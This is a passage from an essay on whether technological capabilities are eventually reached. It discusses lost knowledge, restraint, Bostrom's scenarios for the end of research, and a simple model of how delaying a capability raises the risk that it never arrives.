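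But they did make it again. Losing knowledge makes a capability harder to regain without making it impossible, and somebody who wants it enough can put in the extra work. They may also find another way to do the same thing. Nobody today knows the exact recipe for Greek fire, the burning liquid that the Byzantine navy sprayed at enemy ships, but modern armies have had flamethrowers for over a century.

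Lost knowledge doesn't directly contradict the conjecture either, because a capability counts as attained once somebody has demonstrated it, even if everyone later forgets how to do it. Losing knowledge is a bigger threat to capabilities that nobody has attained yet. If the people with one of the necessary skills retire, somebody who wanted the capability would train replacements, but if nobody wants it yet, each skill will survive only if it is useful for something else.

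Restraint and forgetting can also reinforce each other. If every country gave up its nuclear weapons and stopped training designers, the loss of skill would lengthen the time needed to rebuild the weapons with each decade, though better computers and machine tools would shorten it. On MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, restraint is therefore more likely to last than the usual view suggests, but only if skills fade faster than general tools replace them.

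### When research itself ends

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau, and a *posthuman* condition, in which people or their successors have far greater abilities than we do. In the first three, many possible capabilities might never arrive. If that is because research has ended, it does not refute the conjecture, which applies only if research continues.

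Extinction is the simplest case. If nobody is left to do research, the condition fails, whatever people had achieved by then. Bostrom notes that the cumulative chance of extinction can only rise with time, because extinction is permanent.

Recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls apart and recovers without ever getting much beyond its present level, is harder to classify. Bostrom doubts that this could go on indefinitely, but suppose it did, and that research resumed after every collapse. If his box of sand takes 5,000 years to fill and somebody empties it every 1,000 years, it will never be full, even though people spend most of their time pouring. A critic could call this a counterexample, since research never stops for good. Bostrom's wording would allow him to reply that research has effectively ceased if collapses keep destroying its results, but he doesn't say how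 long or how complete a break has to be.

On a plateau, technology stays at roughly one level for a very long time. Whether a plateau refutes the conjecture depends on its cause. If a world government has frozen society and stopped research, the conjecture's condition is not met. If people have already attained every important capability, the conjecture has come true. But if they keep doing research in many fields and still find the remaining capabilities too hard, or never try for some that they could reach, the conjecture is false. Somebody living on the plateau might struggle to tell which was the case.

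Research could also fade away without any disaster. The economist Charles Jones showed in 2022 that if ideas come from people and the population keeps shrinking, the growth of knowledge eventually stops. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year forever, research would not end in any particular year, but all future research would add up to only 100 years' worth at today's level.

All of this makes delay more serious than it first appears. Suppose that neglect delays a capability by *D* years, and that each year there is a chance *s* that research ends for good. If research lasts until the prioritised capability arrives, the chance that it ends before the neglected one follows is:

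1 − e^(−sD)

The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year in order to discount the future. The figure was not measured, but it illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a capability would get a budget of $100 million if prioritised and $1 million if neglected. If costs fall by 10% a year, neglect delays the capability by 46 years, and there is a 4.5% chance that extinction ends research during the delay and the capability never arrives. If costs fall by only 1% a year, the delay is 461 years and the chance rises to 37%.
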